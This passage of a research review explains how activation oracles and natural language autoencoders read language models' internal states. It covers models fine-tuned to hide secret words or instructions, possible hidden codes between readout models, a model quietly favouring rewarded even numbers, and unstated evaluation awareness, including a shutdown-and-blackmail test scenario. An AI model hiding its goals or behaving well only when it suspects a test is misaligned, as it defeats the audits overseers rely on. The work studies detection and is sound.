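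Karvonen and colleagues compared four training mixes on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mix did best on ten. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later trained oracles to read Claude Opus 4.6's activations, first on PastLens and then on Pan and colleagues' questions. Starting with PastLens often worked about as well as the more compute-intensive first stage they were proposing. But on one test, oracles trained on two or three million PastLens examples tried to write out the preceding text instead of answering the question.

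### Models with something to hide

The main tests used target models that researchers had fine-tuned to conceal something. The oracle had trained only on activations from the model before this fine-tuning. In a game called Taboo, each of 20 target models hints at a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. Other targets treat the user as male or as female but deny knowing the user's gender. The last target receives an instruction encoded in base64 and follows it without revealing it.

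The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%, but prompting the target model worked better than either. It got the user's gender right about 97% of the time, on a question with two possible answers.

Taboo is the most informative of these because the word never appears in the text, so an oracle can't find it by reconstructing the input. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, add that without the activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all 20 words and could be right at most 5% of the time. A score of 21% is therefore good evidence of privileged information. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each task and used the one that did better on a separate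 set of prompts. An auditor would need to know some of the answers already to choose a question that way.

The researchers also fine-tuned six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave each model and its original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle received the difference and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An AI agent read the oracle's answers, questioned the models, and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, which corresponds to naming the right field. Agents using an earlier interpretability method scored the same, and agents with neither tool scored slightly lower. If a readout mentions risky investments here, the words are unlikely to have come from the joke or the question.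 But agents did only slightly better with the oracle than without it, which suggests that it didn't add much.

On a new version of Li and colleagues' test with invented people and shuffled facts, oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. This result is harder to interpret because the target models themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no versions of the same questions. If a model can use a fact only when a question is worded one way, its activations may not contain that fact in a form an oracle could read.

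Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. In a summary for Anthropic, they give an example of how this could mislead. A target model may represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict nationality may infer it from those facts and wrongly attribute the inference to the target model.

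### Tests where the nearby text doesn't help

A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to practical safety work. About half of the free-text answers were too vague to check, and others were specific but wrong. When the target model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle mentioned the letters of BANANA. Counting the arrangements of those letters is a standard textbook exercise that uses a similar formula, so the oracle may have identified the kind of problem and filled in a common example.

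Right answers were difficult to interpret as well, because the oracle could have recovered the nearby text and answered from that. The team therefore designed tasks where this shortcut would not help:

- They gave the target model sums to do without written reasoning and asked the oracle for the coming answer. It kept producing the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.
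- They compared activations from identical phrases, such as "That means we only need to", in problems with and without a crucial piece of information. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases.
- They asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the team removed cases that another model could answer from the preceding text.
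- They asked whether the user's stated preference had influenced an answer. The oracle's AUC was 0.60. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork.

Some of these failures may not be errors by the oracle. If a target model doesn't detect that a problem is missing a length, its internal state may be nearly the same as if the length had been given, and then the oracle is correct to give the same answer in both cases. The oracles also had some successes. When the team shifted a target model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text.

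### Changing the training questions

Bauer and colleagues, also at MATS, blamed much of the vagueness and invention on Pan and colleagues' training data. If the activations don't contain a detail of a long instruction, training the oracle to answer a question about that detail correctly teaches it to guess.

The replacement data starts from the target model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations, which are the only activations the oracle receives. This ties the training answer to what the target model wrote next. But nobody checked that the activations contained the answer. An oracle that starts as a copy of the target model could recover the problem and continue the reasoning itself.

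Bauer and colleagues also took activations from five neighbouring layers, used the target model's own writing for the task of predicting nearby text, and doubled the strength at which activations enter the oracle. To measure the effect, they built AObench, which includes the MATS tasks above. It tests, among other things, whether an answer changes when the tokens stay the same but the context differs, whether the oracle invents details, and whether its answers are specific enough to be wrong. The overall score, adjusted so that guessing earns zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing Pan and colleagues' data gave the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310.

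The new data at first seemed to make invention worse, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. The score for avoiding invented details then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, with the last few points coming from the stronger injection. They explain that a single token rarely determines a language model's whole answer, and that a stronger vector helps overcome this. They still say that their oracles hallucinate frequently and that the language models grading open-ended answers are noisy.

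### What the question contributes

Because the translator's prior depends on the question, rewording the question can change the readout even when the activation stays the same.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. It tested an oracle on activations from text in which the target model had already stated its answer, so a working oracle should have found it. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 of the 16 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. A closed question listing the possible answers recovered what the open questions had missed. So when an oracle fails to find something, the failure means little unless the same wording has worked on a case where the answer is known.

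Questions can bias an oracle towards "no" as well as "yes". Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" by default. On one test for flattery of the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But comparing the scores it gave "Yes" and "No" before it answered produced an AUC of 0.83, so the scores contained information that the default answer hid. Bauer and colleagues think this explains much of the poor result that the first MATS team reported on a similar task. It can't be the whole explanation, because that team's figure of 0.60 was also an AUC.

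Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording questions moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, the target model deliberately gave poor answers to unsafe requests. Asking "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests an explanation that "Why did the assistant answer with this?" leaves open. In another case, involving a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle responded with a theory about memorable brand names, claiming that users chose "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds. Asking why the assistant did something presupposes a reason, and a language model can always write one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their minimal training recipe, which used a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse. They nevertheless give more weight to unprompted readouts. If a researcher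 asks whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle can guess from the question, whereas a translator that mentions Russian without being asked has no such hint.

### Asking the same question about the wrong activation

Suppose a researcher has 100 word problems like Carmen's. For each, they give the oracle an activation from the target model and ask it a leading question, such as "Has the model worked out that the crosswords take 30 minutes?" The oracle says "yes" 84 times. The researcher can measure how much the question contributed to those answers by asking it about activations that shouldn't support a "yes".

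They then shuffle the activations, so that each question is paired with an activation from a different problem that doesn't involve the number in the question. Suppose the oracle now says "yes" 78 times, compared with 84 for the right activations. With 100 questions in each group, the standard error of that six-point difference is about 5.5 points, so the oracle may not be reading anything relevant. Even if the difference is real, a "yes" is only about 1.08 times (84/78) as likely with the right activation as with a wrong one. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had worked out the 30 should raise that to only about 52% after a "yes".

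Now suppose they ask an open question, "Which number has the model just worked out?", and the oracle gives the expected number for 40 of the right activations and 2 of the shuffled ones. This score is far below 84%, but each expected answer is much better evidence because the oracle is 20 times as likely to give it with the right activation as with a shuffled one.

A control activation from an unrelated text, such as a recipe, may lead the oracle to say "no" only because the topic is wrong, which makes the question look less leading than it is. A mean activation, averaged over many problems, keeps what the problems have in common and blurs the details. But the oracle may never have been trained on such a vector, and the injection formula scales it up to full strength, which removes any sign that the input is weak. Shuffling activations among problems of the same type avoids both difficulties.

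Researchers have started to use controls of this kind. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have a known quirk. It applies the judge for one family of quirks to readouts from models with other quirks, to estimate how often a match arises by chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks the oracle whether the target model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", also asks with the two words swapped, and averages the results. This cancels a bias toward whichever word comes last, but not a general bias toward "evaluation". Shuffled activations would show how strong that general bias is.

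The first MATS team asked oracles for Qwen3 what the target model was hiding about topics censored in China. As the simplest control, they also asked without supplying any activations. The oracles sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. They had started as copies of Qwen3 and so had learned the same facts, and their training seems to have made them less likely to withhold those facts.

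Passing the shuffled control doesn't rule out the shortcut, because an oracle that recovers the problem's text and does the multiplication itself will also output "yes" for the right activation and "no" for the others.

### Confidence and abstention

An oracle would be much safer to use if it could indicate when it was guessing. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of getting a confidence score from four oracles on the secret-word game, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. They asked the oracle to write down its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. They also sampled twenty answers and measured how often the most common one came up. In a forced choice, they scored all 20 candidate words directly and took the most probable. The AUC columns show how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

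| Oracle | Correct, free text | Correct, forced choice | AUC, written number | AUC, agreement of samples | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the larger Qwen oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

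The gap between free text and forced choice also shows that the question's wording affects the answer. Almost none of the wrong free-text answers named any of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often copying a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, they picked the right word when given a forced choice. They had some information about the word, but the question's wording kept it out of their free-text answers.

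An oracle can abstain when its sampled answers disagree. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%. These methods work on existing oracles. The first MATS team's report had called for training an oracle to express uncertainty, but that is still a proposal in this work.

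Both remedies work better for the secret-word game than for hidden reasoning. Forced choice needs a list of possible answers, and Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor looking for an unknown objective won't have one. Checking for agreement filters out guesses that vary between samples, but an oracle strongly biased toward answering that the crosswords take 30 minutes can give that answer in all twenty samples without using the activation. Drawing another twenty samples with a shuffled activation would reveal this, because agreement would stay just as high.

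## Natural Language Autoencoders: readouts trained to reconstruct the state

An activation oracle needs a question, which can reveal the answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic described the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works without one. One model translates an activation into a few short passages of text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must carry a good deal of information about the activation. The sentences can still be false, and much of the later work on NLAs examines how often they are.

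### A round trip through English

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English. One half, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. It is prompted to describe a vector, and the activation h, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token's input vector in the prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five snippets. The other half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the snippets, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

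Write V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and z for the text. Training reduces the average squared error:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(z | h)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so only its direction matters. They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − R(z)‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 from the activations to their mean and 0.15 from the activations to their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7.

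The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Given z, each update moves its output closer to h. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because it samples words and no gradient passes through the choice of a word. It learns by reinforcement instead, with the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖²

For open-weight target models, the researchers used a method called GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and scores each against the rest of its group:

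Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes descriptions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the activation comes from Carmen's crossword problem, and the verbalizer writes one description about puzzles and another about cooking times. The description about puzzles will probably lead to a reconstruction closer to h, so training shifts the verbalizer towards writing about puzzles without anyone having to know what the activation contains.

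### Where the English comes from

The loss doesn't require z to be readable. In early experiments that went straight to reinforcement learning, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised stage called the warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One text about sixteenth-century Korea breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list includes the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the lists.

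The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with gains roughly linear in the log of the number of training steps.

Claude has no access to the activation, so it guesses from the text what a model might be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. As with Pan and colleagues' training data, nobody checked the answers against the activations.

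During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to where it started. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it, the penalty compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

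r(h, z) − β · KL(V ‖ V₀)

where V₀ is the warm-started verbalizer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used β = 0.01 for NLAs that read Qwen3-8B. The original recipe also applied a logarithm to the reward, to limit the influence of a few very large errors. The logarithm lost its purpose once all activations had length 1, and informal tests suggested that the writing was better without it.

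The warm start and the penalty make the readouts readable, but they probably preserve patterns of content as well as grammar. A verbalizer that has learned from Claude's lists to include names and quotations will tend to keep including them, whether or not the activation contains them.

### What the reconstruction score leaves open

Consider three texts that a verbalizer might write about an activation from Carmen's problem:

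- "The model has multiplied 10 by 3 and now holds 30."
- "Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and has 3 to solve."
- "Sarah takes 12 minutes to bake a tray of biscuits and has 4 trays."

Any of these texts could earn a good reward. The text about Carmen describes no reasoning, but the reconstructor is built from the target model's own layers, so reading the problem puts it in a similar state, which reflects any multiplication the target model has done by that point. The text about Sarah is false, but it could still earn a good reward if the verbalizer regularly writes about biscuits when it receives an activation from a problem about minutes per item, because the reconstructor will learn which activations go with biscuits.

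Šekrst and Geld point out that a sentence can identify a state without describing what the state does, and that identification is all the reconstructor needs. Training also does little to make readouts include small details. If the number 30 accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, omitting it from a readout lowers FVE by at most about 0.01, even though someone studying the model's arithmetic may be looking for that number.

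Chalnev (2026) had raised many of these concerns in March in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, after independently developing a closely related design. This version reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and uses cosine similarity for the reward. Its warm start used about 50,000 examples, consisting of questions about activations and nearby-token prediction tasks, with no summaries by Claude.

Chalnev took 1,000 activations, wrote a description of each, turned the descriptions back into vectors and looked for the original activation nearest to each vector, which was the right one 95.7% of the time. The descriptions were therefore very specific, but often wrong. In a problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one readout had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval score mostly confirmed that activations could be recovered from their descriptions, not that the descriptions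 were good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats this as the earliest evidence that the training objective identifies activations without describing them.

An arithmetic test in the same post is more worrying for anyone who wants to read hidden reasoning. Chalnev gave the target model expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and translated the activation at the final space, with 50 problems at each level of difficulty. The readout contained the exact answer for 46% of problems with one-digit answers and for none of the problems with two- or three-digit answers. It mostly contained common numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. The MATS team had seen much the same with activation oracles, but couldn't be sure that the answers were in the activations. Chalnev trained a linear probe at the same position, and it got the first digit of the two-digit answers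 right every time, so the activations held at least that much of the answers that the readouts got wrong.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which NLAs with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy, although their explanations differed in plausibility. If more and less plausible explanations can score nearly the same, readers can't use the score to decide which to believe.

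### False claims about the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readouts became more informative during training. A grader that saw only the readout did better on five kinds of test with known answers as the FVE rose, though some gains were small. For the NLA that reads Claude Opus 4.6, classification accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. They note that a model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that an NLA provides privileged information.

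To study confabulation, they ran the same NLA on text of the kind used in pretraining. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims in each readout that could be checked against the text, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by specificity. It was generally reliable but put some claims in the wrong category.

Claims about themes, such as that a passage concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the readout named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, which the passage didn't mention. The verbalizer's prior would produce this error if the activation carried the topic but not the source, because the annals are an obvious guess for that topic.

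The researchers also translated the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier readouts contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence therefore helps filter out details that the verbalizer invents anew at each token. It will be less effective against guesses based on the topic, because neighbouring activations share the topic and can lead the verbalizer to make the same guess at all ten tokens.

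In another test, they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These trends held on average but were noisy for individual texts, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. The reward can also favour a related false claim, such as the name of the wrong Korean chronicle, over no claim at all.

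False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout reinforcement learning, although training should have reduced it if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation. They also acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation contains and describe structure that isn't there. The warm start may also contribute to the false claims, since Claude's lists contain details from the text that a single activation may not preserve.

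The study covers only claims about the input text. Nobody has a reference answer for "the model suspects a trick" or "the model plans to end the line with a rhyme", so the error rate for claims about the model's thinking is unknown. It could be lower than the rate for claims about the text if activations hold current plans more clearly than names from earlier in the text, or higher because researchers can check an invented quotation against the text but can't check an invented plan that way.

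### Reruns on open models

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models with the same recipe. As reconstruction improved, the readouts contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects. An index averaging the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Unsupported claims alone increased by up to 11 percentage points. In the warm-start experiment they cite, plausibility also fell during training.

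The two teams used different target models, judges and definitions. Lek and colleagues count a claim against the readout if the source text contradicts it or simply doesn't support it, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted claims that were verifiably false. An unsupported claim could still be true of the model's state, so these percentages aren't the share of readouts that misdescribe the state. They are very high all the same:

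| Target model | NLA released by Anthropic | Rerun of the recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |

These readouts were also informative. A judge that saw only the readout picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 95% of the time. Lek and colleagues also compared readouts for closely matched texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the correct answer was, on geometric average, about two to three times as probable with the right readout as with the wrong one. A few hundred updates later, the ratio was between three and eleven. So the readouts came to contain both more information about the input and more unsupported claims about it.

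Flow-NLA, in the last column, is their attempt at a better reward, because the ordinary one ignores some useful information. When h and the estimate u both have length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2h·u. Averaged over all the activations that fit a text z, the lowest achievable error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of those activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that narrows it to "left or right" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the lowest error stays at 2 and the reward doesn't increase.

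Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the text "left or right" indicates that the original was "right". With this reward, the readouts' usefulness rose about as much as before, while unsupported claims stayed near or below their level after the warm start. However, 61% to 73% of claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward favours predicting the activation over agreeing with the source, and that it doesn't guarantee that the claims are true or that the readout faithfully describes how the model works.

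Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. For the last 50 steps of training, a Claude model scored each readout against the text and several sampled continuations. The reward substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims and did little harm elsewhere, except that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activation.

In an earlier attempt, Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, and the readouts became vague. One source text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola, while the penalised one produced "likely university setting". They count the vagueness as a failure, but if the activation doesn't identify the university, the vague readout is more faithful. A larger limitation is that the method doesn't directly correct claims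 about the model's reasoning. The scoring instructions neither reward nor penalise claims about its inner state, because the judge can't check them.

In one test related to reasoning, Qwen3-8B had to answer competition maths problems immediately, and the NLA translated its activation from just before the answer. A judge given the problem and the answer decided whether the readout mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Scores improved early in training and then declined while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that naming the technique may not help the reconstructor enough to justify including it in a short text. Even the early improvement is weak evidence of faithful readouts, because a verbalizer could name the textbook technique from the type of problem alone.

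### Hidden codes and copied text

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code, using word order or odd phrasing to pass on information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such steganography by altering the readouts and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. Paraphrasing the readouts, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

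Two other changes lowered it substantially, and the gap may have grown late in training. One rewrote the readout to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, and the other compressed the readout to two or three sentences. The researchers reply that both changes remove information, so a drop is expected and isn't clear evidence of a code.

The coherence result raises another problem. If removing contradictions hurts reconstruction, then contradictory claims were helping the reconstructor, and they can't all be true. An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how false claims might help. The source text gives a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the last two share enough letters with "Grizzell" that they may point the reconstructor in roughly the right direction.

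A paraphrase would keep those names, so the paraphrasing test can rule out a code in the phrasing but not one in the choice of false facts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much the reconstruction worsens when a claim is flipped, and describes a case where the reconstruction depended on wording whose stated content was false. This can happen without a deliberate code, because the reconstructor only has to learn which states accompany the verbalizer's usual mistakes.

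A readout can also score well by copying the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw readouts quote sentences from the context, though quotation didn't dominate. They argue that an NLA can't copy everything, because a readout has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. But it may not need to. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no readout, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA they compared it with, which receives activations from 12 positions, reached about 0.8. Its readouts quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

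Copying can't account for every correct readout, however. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each word-hiding model in the Taboo game and translated the difference. The readouts recovered the secret word for most of the models. This is fairly good evidence of privileged information, because the subtraction should leave less of the input text for a verbalizer to copy. But a secret word that the model was trained to hint at is an easier target than a step in a calculation.

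### Changing the readout and putting it back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using readouts to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. They do this in Anthropic's audits, where they also use NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem and that they outweighed the tool's result. This agreement supports an arithmetic readout better than a high FVE does, because attribution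 graphs don't depend on the verbalizer's prose.

The reconstructor also makes a more direct test possible, because it can turn an edited readout into a vector. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the readout suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbits in the readout to mice, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then computed

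Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The change worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" roughly equally common as the new ending. Some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the direction from rabbit to mouse, as the reconstructor represents it, can affect the rhyme. It doesn't show that the rest of the readout is accurate. The readout also mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header that wasn't in the prompt, and because both versions contained that header, the subtraction largely removes its effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that the edit may have made "mouse" more likely in general, without replacing one plan with another.

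They also tried a stricter version, replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. The test on Opus may therefore have failed because they used the wrong layer, but the rebuilt state could not replace the real one on that model.

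The edit from reward to penalty avoids the problem of promoting a particular word. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed the readout at the token ending the formula from "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized", averaged the resulting vector over five readouts, and added it at that token only. Odd answers were much more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

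Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the readout captured the model's underlying belief about the situation, which then influenced its choice. Šekrst and Geld take the edit to show only that the state is causally connected to the choice. In their view, the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised.

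The weaker reading seems right. The rule was in the system prompt, so a readout could mention it just by recovering the input. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that it doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a weak baseline. "Penalty" might act as a general warning that makes the model follow the user's request more carefully, whichever numbers the readout mentions. Editing the readout to "odd is penalized" would help test this. If odd answers increased again, the model would be responding to the warning rather than the rule.

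## Reading beliefs that a model does not state

Auditors can check a readout such as "the model thinks it is being tested" against text only if the model writes the same thing itself. But they particularly want to know about this belief, which researchers call evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will still pass the test.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions it in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute showing that this count can mislead. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking afterwards can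 also mislead, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while working.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked in NLA readouts for the model's belief that it was being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. In their example, the model decided against blackmail. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but a readout included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". However, the verbalizer is also a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could have found the scenario suspicious itself.

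### Fifty readouts per transcript

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and translated the activation at each. A language model graded every readout, and one positive marked the whole transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

This agreement shows that the grader classifies readouts much as its designers do, not that the readouts are true. The grader also counts some fairly weak statements as awareness. One positive readout contained the words "this is a safety evaluation context", but others contained only a remark that a task fitted the format of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, or resembled a question from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A model could recognise a benchmark question without believing that it is being tested.

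The percentages also depend on the number of tokens. If each readout independently has a probability p of a positive grade, the chance of marking a transcript as aware is

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If p = 0.6%, P is 26%. For the same model, P would be 6% with 10 sampled tokens and 70% with 200. Real readouts from one transcript aren't independent, but P still depends on how many tokens are sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary.

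### Three manipulations

Since nobody can observe the belief directly, the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the measure followed.

The researchers first compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts from ordinary use. Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, against less than 1% for ordinary use of claude.ai. The measure marked 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

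The researchers treat that 4% as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation may not differ from the rate in ordinary coding work. The difference between 26% and less than 1% is much harder to attribute to chance.

The second manipulation was steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. To get the vector, the researchers subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested. Adding the vector at every layer raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness on all six. The six included two sets of exam questions on which the model never mentioned a test. The researchers also reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit. Six showed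 almost no measured or written awareness before steering. On the other three, both kinds of awareness fell steadily as more of the vector was subtracted.

For the third, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question became a message from someone who had just tested a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within noise.

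### Direction without calibration

A measure that responded at random would be unlikely to change in the expected direction under all three manipulations. But measures that report very different rates would pass the same checks. Suppose the model actually suspects it is being tested in 80% of transcripts from one evaluation and 40% from another. A measure that gives 26% and 13% puts them in the right order, and so does one that gives 8% and 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

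Measured awareness can be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, the only one where the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, it was lower than written awareness. Part of the reason is sampling. If a response has 3,000 tokens and the model voices its suspicion in 30 of them, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all 30 about 60% of the time.

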